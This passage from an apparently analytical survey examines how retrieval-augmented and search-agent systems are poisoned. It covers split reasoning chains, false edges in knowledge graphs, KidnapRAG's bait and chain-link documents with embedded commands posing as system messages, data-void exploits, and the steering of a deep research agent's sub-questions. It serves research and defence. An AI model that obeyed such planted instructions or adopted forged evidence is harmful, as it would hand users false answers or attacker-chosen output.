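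Dahal and Xiong designed a control of this kind for a related attack, in which one planted passage produces the false answer only in combination with genuine evidence. They run the model with the planted passage and the evidence together, with each alone, and with neither, and count a case only if the false answer appears with both and in no other condition. The same four runs with InceptionRAG's two passages would show how many of its successes depend on the chain.

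### Whether stronger reasoning raises vulnerability

*InceptionRAG* concludes that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable to this kind of attack. It bases this on comparing four commercial models (Gemini-2.0-Flash, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning and Qwen-3.5-plus) with four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3-8B). The larger models gave the attacker's answer more often. On Natural Questions, for example, the attack success rate was 88.0% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 46.0% for Llama-2-7B.

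The explanation is plausible, since a model that can't combine two passages can't draw a false conclusion from them either. But the two groups differ in much more than reasoning. They come from different developers and were trained differently, and three of the four small models date from 2023. Larger models also tend to follow instructions better, as *InceptionRAG* acknowledges, and the suffixes read much like instructions. A weak model might also score low because it answers badly even without planted text. By late 2026 none of the eight was a leading model, so the trend may not extend to the strongest ones.

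The commercial models' vulnerability doesn't track their reasoning ability either. On Natural Questions, Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning had an attack success rate of 83.6%, higher than the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo (80.3%) but lower than Gemini-2.0-Flash. Without suffixes, Grok was the most vulnerable of the three on Natural Questions and the least vulnerable on MS-MARCO.

Comparisons within one family of models are more informative, but their results conflict. In *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Every attack they tried grew weaker as the models got larger, though all used self-contained documents rather than a split chain. AuthChain's ASR on HotpotQA was almost the same for Llama-3 at 8 billion parameters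 (85%) and 70 billion (86%). In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test without retrieval, the larger of the two Qwen3 models continued from a false step more often.

Resistance to poisoning can also differ widely between model families. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and found Claude markedly more resistant than the others. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five single-document attacks, including AuthChain, on eight models. They found that the attacks lose effectiveness at different rates from one group of models to another, so a trend measured with one attack may not hold for another.

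To separate the effect of reasoning from that of model size, Song and colleagues also compared an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Reasoning training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of older attacks, from 65% to 32% for a planted instruction and from 58% to 51% for PoisonedRAG. The ASR rose from 56% to 61% for their own attack, which writes the false document in the style of a model's reasoning so that the model may mistake it for its own earlier work. With 100 questions, that rise is five answers and could easily be chance. *AdversarialCoT* (2026) extends this idea by repeatedly refining the fabricated reasoning in a single document, and reports success rates up to 23% higher than those of earlier attacks.

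An experiment that uses no false statements supports the claim better. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments into social media feeds that hint at a rumour without asserting it. One feed reports that a police officer was present when the Charlie Hebdo attack began, and later that he died. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts don't establish. Across 1,090 rumours, twelve of fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the suggested conclusions. Two 7-billion-parameter models accepted more of these conclusions when instructed to reason step by step.

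However, some of those conclusions were fairly natural readings of the feed. In another case, the posts report a lost radar signal and a timestamp of 9:39, and the "unsupported" conclusion is that the aircraft disappeared from radar at 9:39. Average acceptance was similar for commercial models (74.4%) and open ones (70.3%), so the experiment provides little evidence that the strongest models are the most vulnerable.

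These results support a narrower claim than the one in *InceptionRAG*. A model needs some ability to combine passages before a split chain can mislead it, and additional reasoning doesn't reliably protect it. It is unknown whether vulnerability keeps rising with ability. A more capable model might also notice that the inferred answer conflicts with eight genuine passages.

### Getting both passages to the model

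A split chain is harder to deliver than a single document because the retriever must return both passages. If it returned each one 90% of the time, independently, it would return both only 81% of the time. In the experiments, however, the default retriever returned both passages in every case on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and in 95% of cases on MS-MARCO. HODOR, the defence that accompanies the attack, has the model answer from each passage separately, so it never reads the two together.

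Such high retrieval rates depend on the attacker knowing roughly what the user will ask. *InceptionRAG* tested this by rewriting each question in five ways while leaving the planted passages unchanged. The retriever still returned both passages 99.9% of the time on average. The test measured only retrieval, not how often the models still gave the false answer. The rewritten questions also kept their full meaning, whereas a follow-up query in a multi-hop system usually covers one hop.

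The paper reports no test with iterative retrieval, which could help or hinder the attack. If the two passages target the *Northern Lantern* question, a system that first searches with the whole question, as IRCoT does, would probably retrieve both at once. A system that begins with "Who directed *Northern Lantern*?" might retrieve one or neither, because that query doesn't mention a birthplace.

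However, a system that finds only the bridge document might search for the proxy next and find the attribute document that way. The two passages would then not have to rank for the same query, and the attribute document would look less suspicious because it would not need the user's question at the top. FORGE, an attack on deep research agents, plants chains of documents for systems that search repeatedly.

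The extra search could also expose the attack. In the World Cup example, a search for the 2016 Olympic winner would probably return genuine pages that name Brazil. No genuine pages would contradict an invented proxy, but a careful system might flag it because only the planted passages mention it.

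## Corrupting links in graph-based retrieval

In the Kern attack, the system identified the wrong director while answering a question. A system with graph-based retrieval can make the same mistake before anyone asks about the film, because it reads the whole collection in advance and stores the facts as a network. If it stores a false director credit, it can reuse that credit for every question that needs the director.

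### How text becomes a path

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, describe how GraphRAG, a Microsoft system, builds its network. It cuts the documents into chunks, and a language model extracts triples from each chunk. A triple consists of two entities and the relation between them. The *Northern Lantern* page would give (*Northern Lantern*, directed by, Ada Moor), and Moor's biography would give (Ada Moor, born in, Hallin). The system then merges all the triples into a knowledge graph, in which entities are nodes and relations are edges. Because Moor appears in both triples, she becomes one node that joins them:

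*Northern Lantern* → directed by → Ada Moor → born in → Hallin

In a graph, the bridge entity is a node and each hop is an edge. Some systems follow edges from the entity named in the question. GraphRAG instead divides the graph into communities of related nodes and has a model summarise each one. Its local search ranks nodes and edges by their similarity to the question, while its global search ranks communities by their summaries. In both cases, a language model answers from what the search returns.

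### Resistance to simple poisoning

*KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why PoisonedRAG's two-part passages work poorly against graph-based retrieval. The part that resembles the question usually contains no complete triple, so it adds nothing to the graph. The other part may produce a few facts, but these are only weakly linked to genuine ones and tend to form a small, isolated community that ranks low. Planted instructions are even less effective, because a command to ignore earlier text contains no entities or relations to extract.

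Chen and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on MuSiQue and two newer question sets, one about stories and one about medicine. Its average attack success rate (ASR) was 79.8% against ordinary RAG, 40.1% against GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% against its global search.

Two other teams found that GraphRAG gave much less protection. *LogicPoison* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that PoisonedRAG did about as well against GraphRAG as against ordinary RAG. With GPT-4o-mini, its success rate on HotpotQA was 66.8% against GraphRAG and 61.8% against ordinary RAG. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the rates were 58.6% against GraphRAG and 64.4% against ordinary RAG. *LogicPoison* counts any output without the correct answer as a success, whereas Chen and colleagues require the attacker's answer. This could explain part of the gap between their findings, because a poisoned graph might lose the correct answer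 without producing the attacker's.

It can't explain the result from Wen and colleagues, who also looked for the attacker's answer and measured an average of 70.4% for PoisonedRAG against GraphRAG. But each of their collections was a single document, so the planted text competed with far less genuine material. The resistance seems to depend on the size of the collection and the type of search, so a defender shouldn't count on it.

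### One false link for many questions

GragPoison, the first attack designed for GraphRAG, targets relations that many questions share. The attacker needs only one text from which the system extracts a false relation, such as (*Northern Lantern*, directed by, Ivo Kern). The system then attaches the false edge to the film's node, where any question that mentions the film can reach it. In ordinary retrieval, a text with the same false credit would have to rank for each search it is meant to corrupt.

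The true edge is still in the graph, so the film now has two directors and the model has to choose between them. GragPoison therefore injects the false relation, repeats it in further text to strengthen it, and embeds it in narratives that mix true and false information. The attacker only needs to add text, but has to guess which relations users' questions will share.

KEPo, an attack proposed by Chen and colleagues, handles the conflict by presenting the true fact as out of date. The attacker first asks the system the target question to learn its current answer. A language model then writes a history that starts before the true fact, includes it, and ends with the false answer, dated to the day of the attack. In the example, the text might say that Moor received the original credit, that a film archive later reviewed the production records, and that the credit has now passed to Kern. Because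 the history mentions real entities, its triples attach to existing communities. Chen and colleagues use the method to change final answers, but it would work equally well for a false bridge.

The table gives the ASR on MuSiQue for the three attacks against ordinary RAG and three graph-based systems. GPT-4o judged whether each output supported the attacker's answer.

| System | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
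|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 84.2% | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 6.3% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 53.6% | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| LightRAG, global search | 39.5% | 50.3% | 57.8% |
| LightRAG, local search | 47.6% | 76.3% | 75.1% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 58.2% | 60.2% | 72.5% |

GragPoison's advantage over PoisonedRAG is largest in local search, where a single edge can rank highly on its own, and nearly disappears in GraphRAG's global search. Chen and colleagues suggest that planted text makes up too little of the collection to affect how whole communities rank.

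On MuSiQue, KEPo barely beats GragPoison in GraphRAG's local search and does slightly worse in LightRAG's. It has a clearer lead on the other two datasets. In GraphRAG's local search, its success rate was 70.3% for stories, compared with 52.4% for GragPoison, and 63.2% for medicine, compared with 28.7%.

The invented history seems to help in a graph. When Chen and colleagues removed both halves of it, KEPo's ASR on the story questions fell from 63.3% to 36.6% in LightRAG's local search, almost exactly matching PoisonedRAG's rate. KEPo had no such lead over PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG, which suggests that the history works at least partly by connecting the false claim to the graph, not only by making the claim look recent.

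These figures come from a team testing a rival attack, so GragPoison might do better when its own designers run it. The main reason to attack a shared relation is to affect many questions with one planted text, but the figures count successes per question and don't measure how many questions each text affects.

### Rewriting the names in existing text

LogicPoison adds no text at all, and instead exchanges names throughout the collection. Xiao and colleagues choose the names in two ways:

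- **Heavily connected nodes.** The attacker can't see the graph, so a standard name-recognition tool counts how many documents mention each entity. The attack selects the most frequent 5% within each type, such as people or organisations.
- **Bridges for particular questions.** A language model reasons through each target question and lists the entities needed to answer it. The attack keeps those that appear in the collection.

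The attack then arranges the selected names of each type in a circle and replaces every name with its neighbour. Each replacement has the same type as the original, such as a person or a date, so the sentences still read normally. A detector that flags unusually unpredictable text scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Xiao and colleagues tested GraphRAG, GFM-RAG and HippoRAG 2 with three language models on 500 questions from each of three datasets. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of system and model.

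| Dataset | LogicPoison | PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 72.6–84.2% | 55.8–71.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 71.4–87.4% | 42.2–75.8% |
| MuSiQue | 87.6–95.0% | 43.0–70.0% |

These rates include questions that the systems would have got wrong even without an attack. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the weakest attacks tested scored about 19%, so ordinary errors probably account for no more than that. They could account for much more on MuSiQue, where the questions are harder.

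The two ways of choosing names have largely overlapping effects. On 2WikiMultihopQA with GraphRAG and GPT-4o-mini, exchanging only the frequent names gave 75.0%, exchanging only the names needed for the questions gave 70.0%, and doing both gave 78.4%. An attacker who doesn't know what users will ask therefore loses little by exchanging only the frequent names.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the damage to broken reasoning paths, but their method doesn't obviously break them. Suppose the attack swaps the names Moor and Kern everywhere. The film page now lists Kern as the director, and Moor's old biography now gives Hallin as Kern's birthplace. The path from the film still ends at Hallin, so the system gives the correct answer. Swapping every mention relabels the nodes without changing the graph's structure.

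The wrong answers must then come from somewhere else. The attack may also rename the film, so the question leads to a different film's page, or rename the town. It may miss some mentions, such as a surname on its own, and leave the biography describing two people.

LogicPoison measured how often a system retrieved every entity in the correct chain. Under attack, the rate fell from 87.1% to 2.6% for HippoRAG 2 and from 80.3% to 4.9% for GFM-RAG. These drops don't establish that the attack broke links in the graph, because a renamed bridge entity would count as missing even if its node still joined the same two facts. The attack also did more damage to ordinary RAG than to any of the graph systems in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model, which means much of its effect can't depend on a graph.

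LogicPoison requires far more access than most attacks in this field. Anyone who can publish a page can attempt GragPoison or KEPo, but a LogicPoison attacker has to change common names wherever they occur. That might be possible for someone who controls a copy of the collection or the software that prepares it, but it isn't realistic for someone who can edit a few Wikipedia articles.

### Smaller edits

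Wen and colleagues show that an attacker may not need to edit so widely. Their targeted attack finds the part of the graph where the target entity is most central, traces it back to the source text and rewrites a few chunks. They tested it on *The Little Prince* and two long Wikipedia pages about financial crises, with 20 to 30 multi-hop questions per text. Against GraphRAG, it produced the attacker's answer in 91.3% of cases on average. The average number of words changed ranged from 155 to 334 across the three texts, and one attack changed only 48 words in a text of 94,496.

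The attacker supposedly can't see the system's graph, yet the method depends on measuring how central an entity is. The attacker would probably have to build a similar graph from the same text.

A second attack in the same paper targets the step where GraphRAG merges references to the same person, such as "Ada Moor", "she" and "the director". If an edit makes one of those references vague, the system may create two nodes for Moor, with the film attached to one and the birthplace to the other, which breaks the path even though no sentence is false.

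Wen and colleagues lowered GraphRAG's accuracy from 95% to 50% by changing 60 words in a text of 134,072, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it only to 85%. The test had so few questions that the fall to 50% represents roughly ten extra errors. They also found that only 28% of the graph's original edges remained, but extraction by a language model can vary between runs, and they don't report how much the graph changes when GraphRAG rebuilds it from unedited text.

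### False triples in a ready-made graph

Some systems search an existing graph, such as Wikidata, instead of extracting one from text. Volunteers can edit Wikidata, so an attacker can insert a false edge directly, without getting it past an extraction model.

*RAG Safety* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can see the graph and add to it, but can't delete anything or inspect the question-answering system. The attacker knows the question but not its correct answer. GPT-4 first suggests five plausible wrong answers. A second model, trained on knowledge graphs, then proposes sequences of relations that could answer the question, such as "directed by" followed by "born in". The attack follows each sequence through genuine edges until one step remains, then adds a false edge from there to a wrong answer. If there are too few places to do this, it picks a random entity as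 a bridge and adds the edges on both sides. It uses only entities and relations already in the graph.

In one case, a user asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. The clean path runs from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish. After the attack, the system also retrieved a path from Chile to Italian, which has a false last hop, and one from Bachelet to Germany to German. The path through Germany resembles the Kern attack, since its first hop is false but German is the language of Germany. The system answered with Italian, German, French and Spanish. Zhao and colleagues don't report separate results for false first and last hops, and their method prioritizes last hops.

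They tested four systems on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large knowledge graph. For each question, the attack added at most 20 triples to a portion of the graph, which averaged about 4,200 triples. As a baseline, they added 20 triples that linked the question's main entity to random others. The table shows WebQSP results as F1, which here measures how well the system's list of answers matches the correct list.

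| System | No attack | Random triples | False paths | Attacker's answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 42.8% |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 14.4% |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 15.0% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 18.9% |

Random triples did little harm, so the damage comes from triples that complete a plausible path. Even for RoG, the attack mostly added wrong answers without removing correct ones. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of questions, down from 85.9%. About two-thirds of WebQSP questions need only one hop. On Complex WebQuestions, where most need two or more, RoG's F1 fell from 54.9 to 36.5.

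The systems retrieved planted triples far more often than they repeated planted answers. RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved at least one planted triple for over 90% of the questions. On Complex WebQuestions, SubgraphRAG repeated a planted answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved a planted triple.

GCR's resistance is harder to explain, but it probably comes from how GCR narrows down the paths before a general-purpose model reads them and chooses among candidate answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR benefits from having this model make the choice. But when they gave RoG the same model, GPT-3.5, for its final answers, RoG still lost 36% of its F1, compared with 10% for GCR.

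The damage grew as the attacker added up to four triples for each wrong answer, then levelled off. By that point RoG rarely gave a fully correct list, so further triples mostly moved wrong answers up the ranking and made the attack easier to notice.

### What an explicit path changes

Once a false edge is in the graph, a reworded question usually leads to the same nodes. Rewording questions lowered LogicPoison's success rate by at most one percentage point, and KEPo's by even less. The attacker still has to know which edge to corrupt, which is easy in a public graph and harder in a private one. Even a private graph may leak through a system's answers. *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, studies an attacker who reconstructs the graph by choosing each query based on earlier responses.

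A defender can check the graph for suspicious edges, such as two "directed by" edges on one film, although some films do have two directors. If the system records which passage each edge came from, it can also flag a credit that is supported by only one recent page. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues build on the same graph structure with HoG-GRAG, a defence that checks a question one hop at a time.

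These advantages shrink when the system answers from community summaries. A summary may mention Kern without showing which edge or page his name came from, and deleting the planted page won't correct the summary until the system rebuilds it. Looking for contradictions also fails if every page that named Moor now names Kern, because no two edges conflict. The defender then needs an older copy of the collection or an outside source to notice the change.

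## Steering a search agent's next query

A search agent writes its own follow-up queries, so an attacker can try to change what it looks up next without first giving it a wrong sub-answer. *FORGE* (2026) points out that earlier poisoning attacks were designed on the assumption that a misleading passage does not affect later questions.

In the *Northern Lantern* example, suppose a planted page claims that the film's published credits are unreliable and that the correct ones appear in the Tessmark Catalogue, which the attacker invented. If the agent searches for the catalogue, the only pages about it are the attacker's, and they can give the director any name and birthplace.

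| | Corrupting a fact (the Kern attack) | Redirecting a query |
|---|---|---|
| First planted claim | Kern directed the film | The Tessmark Catalogue has the correct credits |
| Next query | "Where was Ivo Kern born?" | "Tessmark Catalogue *Northern Lantern*" |
| What the search finds | Kern's genuine biography | Only planted pages |
| Possible final answers | Whatever is true of Kern | Whatever the attacker writes |
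| Visible sign in the search log | A director whom the film's page doesn't name | A search for something unrelated to the question |

Redirecting the query takes more work because the attacker has to write every later page, but only the first page has to compete with genuine pages for a place in the search results.

A data void is a search term with little or no content behind it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested how useful data voids are to an attacker on the live web. They published one page for each of 56 voids and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonar Pro related questions. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a cited source. The rate was 42% for pages on established sites or on new sites that the researchers had submitted for indexing, so even a page with no competitors has to be indexed by the search engine.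 Only 27% of the responses that used or cited a planted page came with a warning. These figures count appearances, which is a weaker test than adoption.

In that study, the user already has the unusual term in mind, perhaps from a forum post. A search agent might pick up the term from a planted page instead, and the user would never see it.

### KidnapRAG's three kinds of document

Choi and colleagues' KidnapRAG attack leads an agent through a series of such searches. The attacker first asks the system the target question and records the search queries it displays. Guerra and colleagues found that ChatGPT's interface revealed such queries in detail, and reported the problem to OpenAI.

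The attacker then plants documents with three roles:

- Bait documents appear in the results for the queries that the attacker observed. They contain the words the agent expects to find but reinterpret them as errors or technical codes. They then present a search for an invented name as necessary to the agent's task.
- Chain-link documents appear when the agent searches for that name. Each gives a reason to continue and supplies the next query.
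- The final document supplies the attacker's wanted output.

Only the bait document depends on the user's question. Choi and colleagues wrote the other documents by hand and reused them for every question. To change the output, an attacker only has to replace one phrase in the final document. The later documents don't need to be optimised for search because nothing else in the collection matches the invented name.

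### Results on two agent designs

Choi and colleagues tested the attack on two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, the latter suited to models trained to reason at length. They ran each design with two language models on 100 questions from each of three datasets. The target output was the same harmful phrase for every question.

The experiments compared KidnapRAG with seven other attacks. Each attack used five planted documents for each query the attacker had observed, and each document began with that query to help it rank. In the table, accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that contain the harmful phrase. "Best rival" is the highest ASR among the seven other attacks, which include PoisonedRAG.

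| Agent and model | Dataset | Accuracy: no attack | Accuracy: PoisonedRAG | Accuracy: KidnapRAG | ASR: PoisonedRAG | ASR: best rival | ASR: KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 68% | 44% | 20% | 8% | 35% | 39% |
| | MuSiQue | 32% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 61% | 66% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 60% | 37% | 9% | 2% | 53% | 54% |
| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | HotpotQA | 75% | 56% | 20% | 8% | 16% | 64% |
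| | MuSiQue | 38% | 20% | 1% | 4% | 21% | 78% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 41% | 9% | 0% | 18% | 62% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | HotpotQA | 71% | 64% | 35% | 4% | 4% | 51% |
| | MuSiQue | 23% | 8% | 7% | 5% | 18% | 57% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 57% | 34% | 29% | 2% | 8% | 46% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | HotpotQA | 68% | 57% | 46% | 9% | 9% | 23% |
| | MuSiQue | 17% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 53% |
| | 2WikiMultihopQA | 58% | 35% | 20% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

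KidnapRAG's ASR ranged from 23% to 78%, while PoisonedRAG's never exceeded 10%. KidnapRAG led the next-best attack by 14 to 57 points in nine of the twelve settings. In the other three, which used ReAct and Qwen, Fake Completion came within five points of it, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Fake Completion uses a single document that falsely states that the agent's task is finished, followed by a new instruction. At least for this model, a long detour was little more effective than a well-placed instruction.

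The comparison may understate what a single document can do. Choi and colleagues took the instruction for Fake Completion and four other competing attacks from KidnapRAG's final document. Obeying that instruction is conditional on earlier steps in the chain, which a single-document attack doesn't have.

All of these attacks could also get planted documents into the results easily. WebThinker retrieved five documents per search, so five planted documents written for one query could fill all the results. On the open web, the bait would have to outrank established pages, although the later documents would still have no competing pages to outrank.

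### How much the detour contributes

Choi and colleagues removed each kind of document in turn, then merged all three into one. The table gives the ASR on HotpotQA in two settings.

| Version | ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | WebThinker, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 39% | 51% |
| No bait | 21% | 9% |
| No chain-links | 28% | 19% |
| No final document | 0% | 0% |
| All three merged into one document | 12% | 6% |

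The merged document contains the same material but is much less effective, with a lower ASR in all twelve settings. Choi and colleagues conclude that the attack depends on leading the agent through a sequence of searches. But merging also puts conflicting commands in one document, to run a new search and to produce a final output. In addition, the full attack gives the agent new commands after every search, and this repetition alone might make it more likely to comply. A fairer control would show the agent the same documents in the same order while it continued with its original queries.

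The version without the final document gives clearer evidence that the detour itself does harm. It can't produce the harmful phrase, but it still cut ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA from 68% to 24% with Qwen and from 75% to 18% with Llama. These agents used their searches on an invented name and seldom returned to the question. WebThinker with QwQ lost much less accuracy, falling from 71% to 61%.

Longer chains tended to work better, up to a point. The next table gives the ASR on HotpotQA by number of chain-links.

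| Chain-links | ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | WebThinker, QwQ-32B | WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 51% | 19% | 3% |
| 1 | 34% | 46% | 26% | 8% |
| 2 | 35% | 61% | 45% | 18% |
| 3 | 37% | 64% | 51% | 19% |
| 4 | 39% | 54% | 31% | 23% |

With 100 questions per cell, differences of a few points mean little, but the gains for the two WebThinker models are too large to dismiss. On 2WikiMultihopQA, ReAct with Qwen reached 54% both with no chain-links and with four. The main results use whichever number of links did best in each setting. This favours KidnapRAG only slightly, since using three links throughout would still have given a range of 19% to 78%.

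In a further test, on WebThinker only, Choi and colleagues hid the agent's reasoning and queries from the attacker. With QwQ, the ASR fell from 51% to 38% on HotpotQA, from 57% to 30% on MuSiQue and from 46% to 36% on 2WikiMultihopQA. With DeepSeek, it stayed at 23% on HotpotQA and dropped by 15 to 20 points on the other two. Hiding the trace helps, but an attacker can evidently still anticipate many of the queries a benchmark question prompts. They also tried three defences, whose effect varied widely between models.

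### Commands or false evidence

KidnapRAG relies heavily on prompt injection, in which planted text gives the model instructions instead of evidence. The final document orders the agent to output the harmful phrase. Choi and colleagues describe the earlier documents as recommending queries, but their examples of these documents also contain direct commands, written to look like system messages. In the one attack trace they print, the agent wrote in its notes that it was following instructions, both when it took its first detour and when it produced its final output.

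This makes PoisonedRAG's low ASR hard to interpret. The kind of false evidence PoisonedRAG supplies could not make a fixed harmful phrase a believable answer to a question about orchids. An agent that rejects such a phrase might still accept that Ivo Kern directed *Northern Lantern*. A second experiment, where the target output was a database command, has the same problem. PoisonedRAG's ASR in that experiment was at most 2%, while KidnapRAG's ranged from 17% to 66%.

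PoisonedRAG also lowered accuracy in all twelve settings, by 7 to 24 points. On MuSiQue, it reduced both WebThinker models to 8% accuracy, compared with 7% and 8% under KidnapRAG. In those two settings, an attacker who only wanted wrong answers would have gained almost nothing from KidnapRAG's detour.

Agents do accept plausible false claims. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AuthChain's self-contained false documents on search agents built on five models, using 100 questions from each of the same three datasets. The agents treated the forged text as valid evidence in 28% to 70% of runs, or 5% to 45% when their instructions included an up-to-date warning about the attack. A simpler attack that only swapped the answer in genuine documents succeeded in 2% to 27% of runs without that warning. A judge model used each agent's reasoning to decide whether the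 attack had succeeded, so these rates aren't directly comparable with those in the KidnapRAG experiments. They are still evidence against the idea that repeated searching makes agents immune to false facts.

The same study shows how an attack can prevent a correct answer without getting its own answer accepted. Wang and colleagues also developed an attack that uses the results of earlier attempts to improve its strategy. In its first round against DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, the agent accepted the forged evidence in 24% of runs and refused to answer in 65%, because it couldn't reconcile the forged and genuine documents. Only 11% of runs produced a correct answer with reasoning free of the forged material. Some of the accuracy lost to PoisonedRAG may have a similar cause.

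### Steering without commands

An attacker can change an agent's next query without giving it any instruction. Zhou and colleagues did this with Wikipedia edits, every one of which they had screened for commands. But the redirected searches led to genuine pages, which limited the wrong answers available to the attacker.

Even a fact that the agent recognises as irrelevant can redirect its search. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted correct answers to questions that closely resembled the user's. In one case, the user asked for a chemical's identification number in the PubChem database, and the planted record gave the chemical's molecular weight, 325.8. The agent noted that this figure looked like a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number.

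Zhang and colleagues call this case "trajectory redirection" but don't count how often it happened. Across twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the planted records lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 points. In one combination they raised it, from 43.0% to 52.3%. The paper's examples include a run in which a planted answer gave the agent a clue it had been missing.

A false fact can also end the search. In a trace from *The Synthetic Web* (2026), GPT-4o searched once, read a false article at the top of the results and answered with 90% confidence, although one more search would have found three accurate articles. A page that answers the question gives an agent little reason to continue. An attacker who wants the agent to search again therefore has to leave something unresolved, as the Tessmark page does by omitting the director's name.

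Product recommendations offer a more natural way to do this, because an agent that finds an unfamiliar product has good reason to look it up. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) invented products and wrote a buying guide for each, linked to six supporting pages that imitated reviews, news reports and other sources. After the first round of searching, agents searched for the product by name in 16.5% to 35.9% of runs, compared with 7.4% to 20.7% when the product had only one page. Those searches returned only planted pages. Agents recommended the product in 56% to 75% of runs, compared with 36% to 61% when it had only one page.

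The extra searches probably explain only part of that increase. Compared with the linked set, six separately written pages with no links between them prompted more searches for the product in three of six comparisons but led to fewer recommendations in all six. In another test, where GPT-5.1 had to open the buying guide first, adding links to the guide slightly reduced searches for the product but raised recommendations from 77% to 89% on one set of queries and from 70% to 93% on the other. An agent can follow links from one planted page to another without making a new query. Ye and colleagues themselves placed the product fifth in the first results, so their figures don't measure how often an agent would find such pages on the open web.

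A careful agent should look up an unfamiliar name, so this kind of steering is difficult to distinguish from fact-checking. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a check on an invented brand only if the agent then opens a new page from outside the attack. An agent that searches for the brand but reads only more planted reviews has verified nothing, even if its search log looks like careful checking.

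None of these experiments combines KidnapRAG's route to an invented topic with ordinary false claims and a believable wrong answer. Researchers could test that combination by replacing the commands in KidnapRAG's documents with third-person statements, and the harmful phrase with a wrong answer of the right type. Making each change separately would show how much of the ASR depends on commands. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two versions of text hidden in a web page's code, one that addresses commands to the agent and one that imitates evidence. In agenda seeding, an attack on deep research agents that Luo and colleagues tested, the planted page proposes a new criterion for comparing products, which the attacker hopes the agent will look up, and contains no commands.

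## Steering the plan of a deep research agent

A planted page can also bias the sub-questions that a deep research agent plans. The agent may then run several searches on the attacker's topic and write a section of its report about it.

### How a slanted sub-question finds more planted text

Suppose a user asks for a report on the visual style of *Northern Lantern*. The agent runs a preliminary search before it plans, and the results include the film's page, two genuine reviews and a planted essay. The essay credits the film's look to the Corvik school, a movement in night photography that the attacker invented. The agent then writes three sub-questions:

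- Who photographed the film, and with what equipment?
- What did critics write about its lighting?
- How did the Corvik school influence it?

The first two lead mostly to genuine pages. The third, like a search for the Tessmark Catalogue, leads to more planted pages, which the agent summarises as findings. The sub-question adds to the problem because it is about how the school influenced the film, not whether the school existed. The other two branches continue normally, so most of the report is accurate and the false section looks as well researched as the rest.

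GPT Researcher's *Introducing Deep Research* (2025) describes how one open-source agent carries early results into later searches. It writes several queries, each with a stated research goal. After each search it proposes follow-up questions, then builds the next round of queries from the old goal and those questions. By default, according to GPT Researcher's *Deep Research*, the agent starts with four queries and goes two levels deep. The published code halves the number of queries at the second level, so each of the first four leads to two more, making twelve in all. One slanted query at the start could therefore influence three of the twelve, counting itself and the two that follow from it.

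Logs from real use suggest that agents take query words from the text they retrieve. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, studied 14.4 million search requests that agents sent to a research search service. On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in text returned earlier in the session, and the share was 78% when the agent was narrowing its search. This doesn't prove that the earlier text supplied the words, since the model might have produced them anyway. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied logs that 613 users donated and found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek also draw on retrieved pages when they rewrite their queries.

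### An argument spread over five documents

The FORGE attack is designed to get a whole false storyline into a report. *FORGE* gives the example of a user who asks about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker wants the report to conclude that mainstream magnetic fusion has failed and that sonofusion, which would use sound waves to trigger fusion in a liquid, has become dominant.

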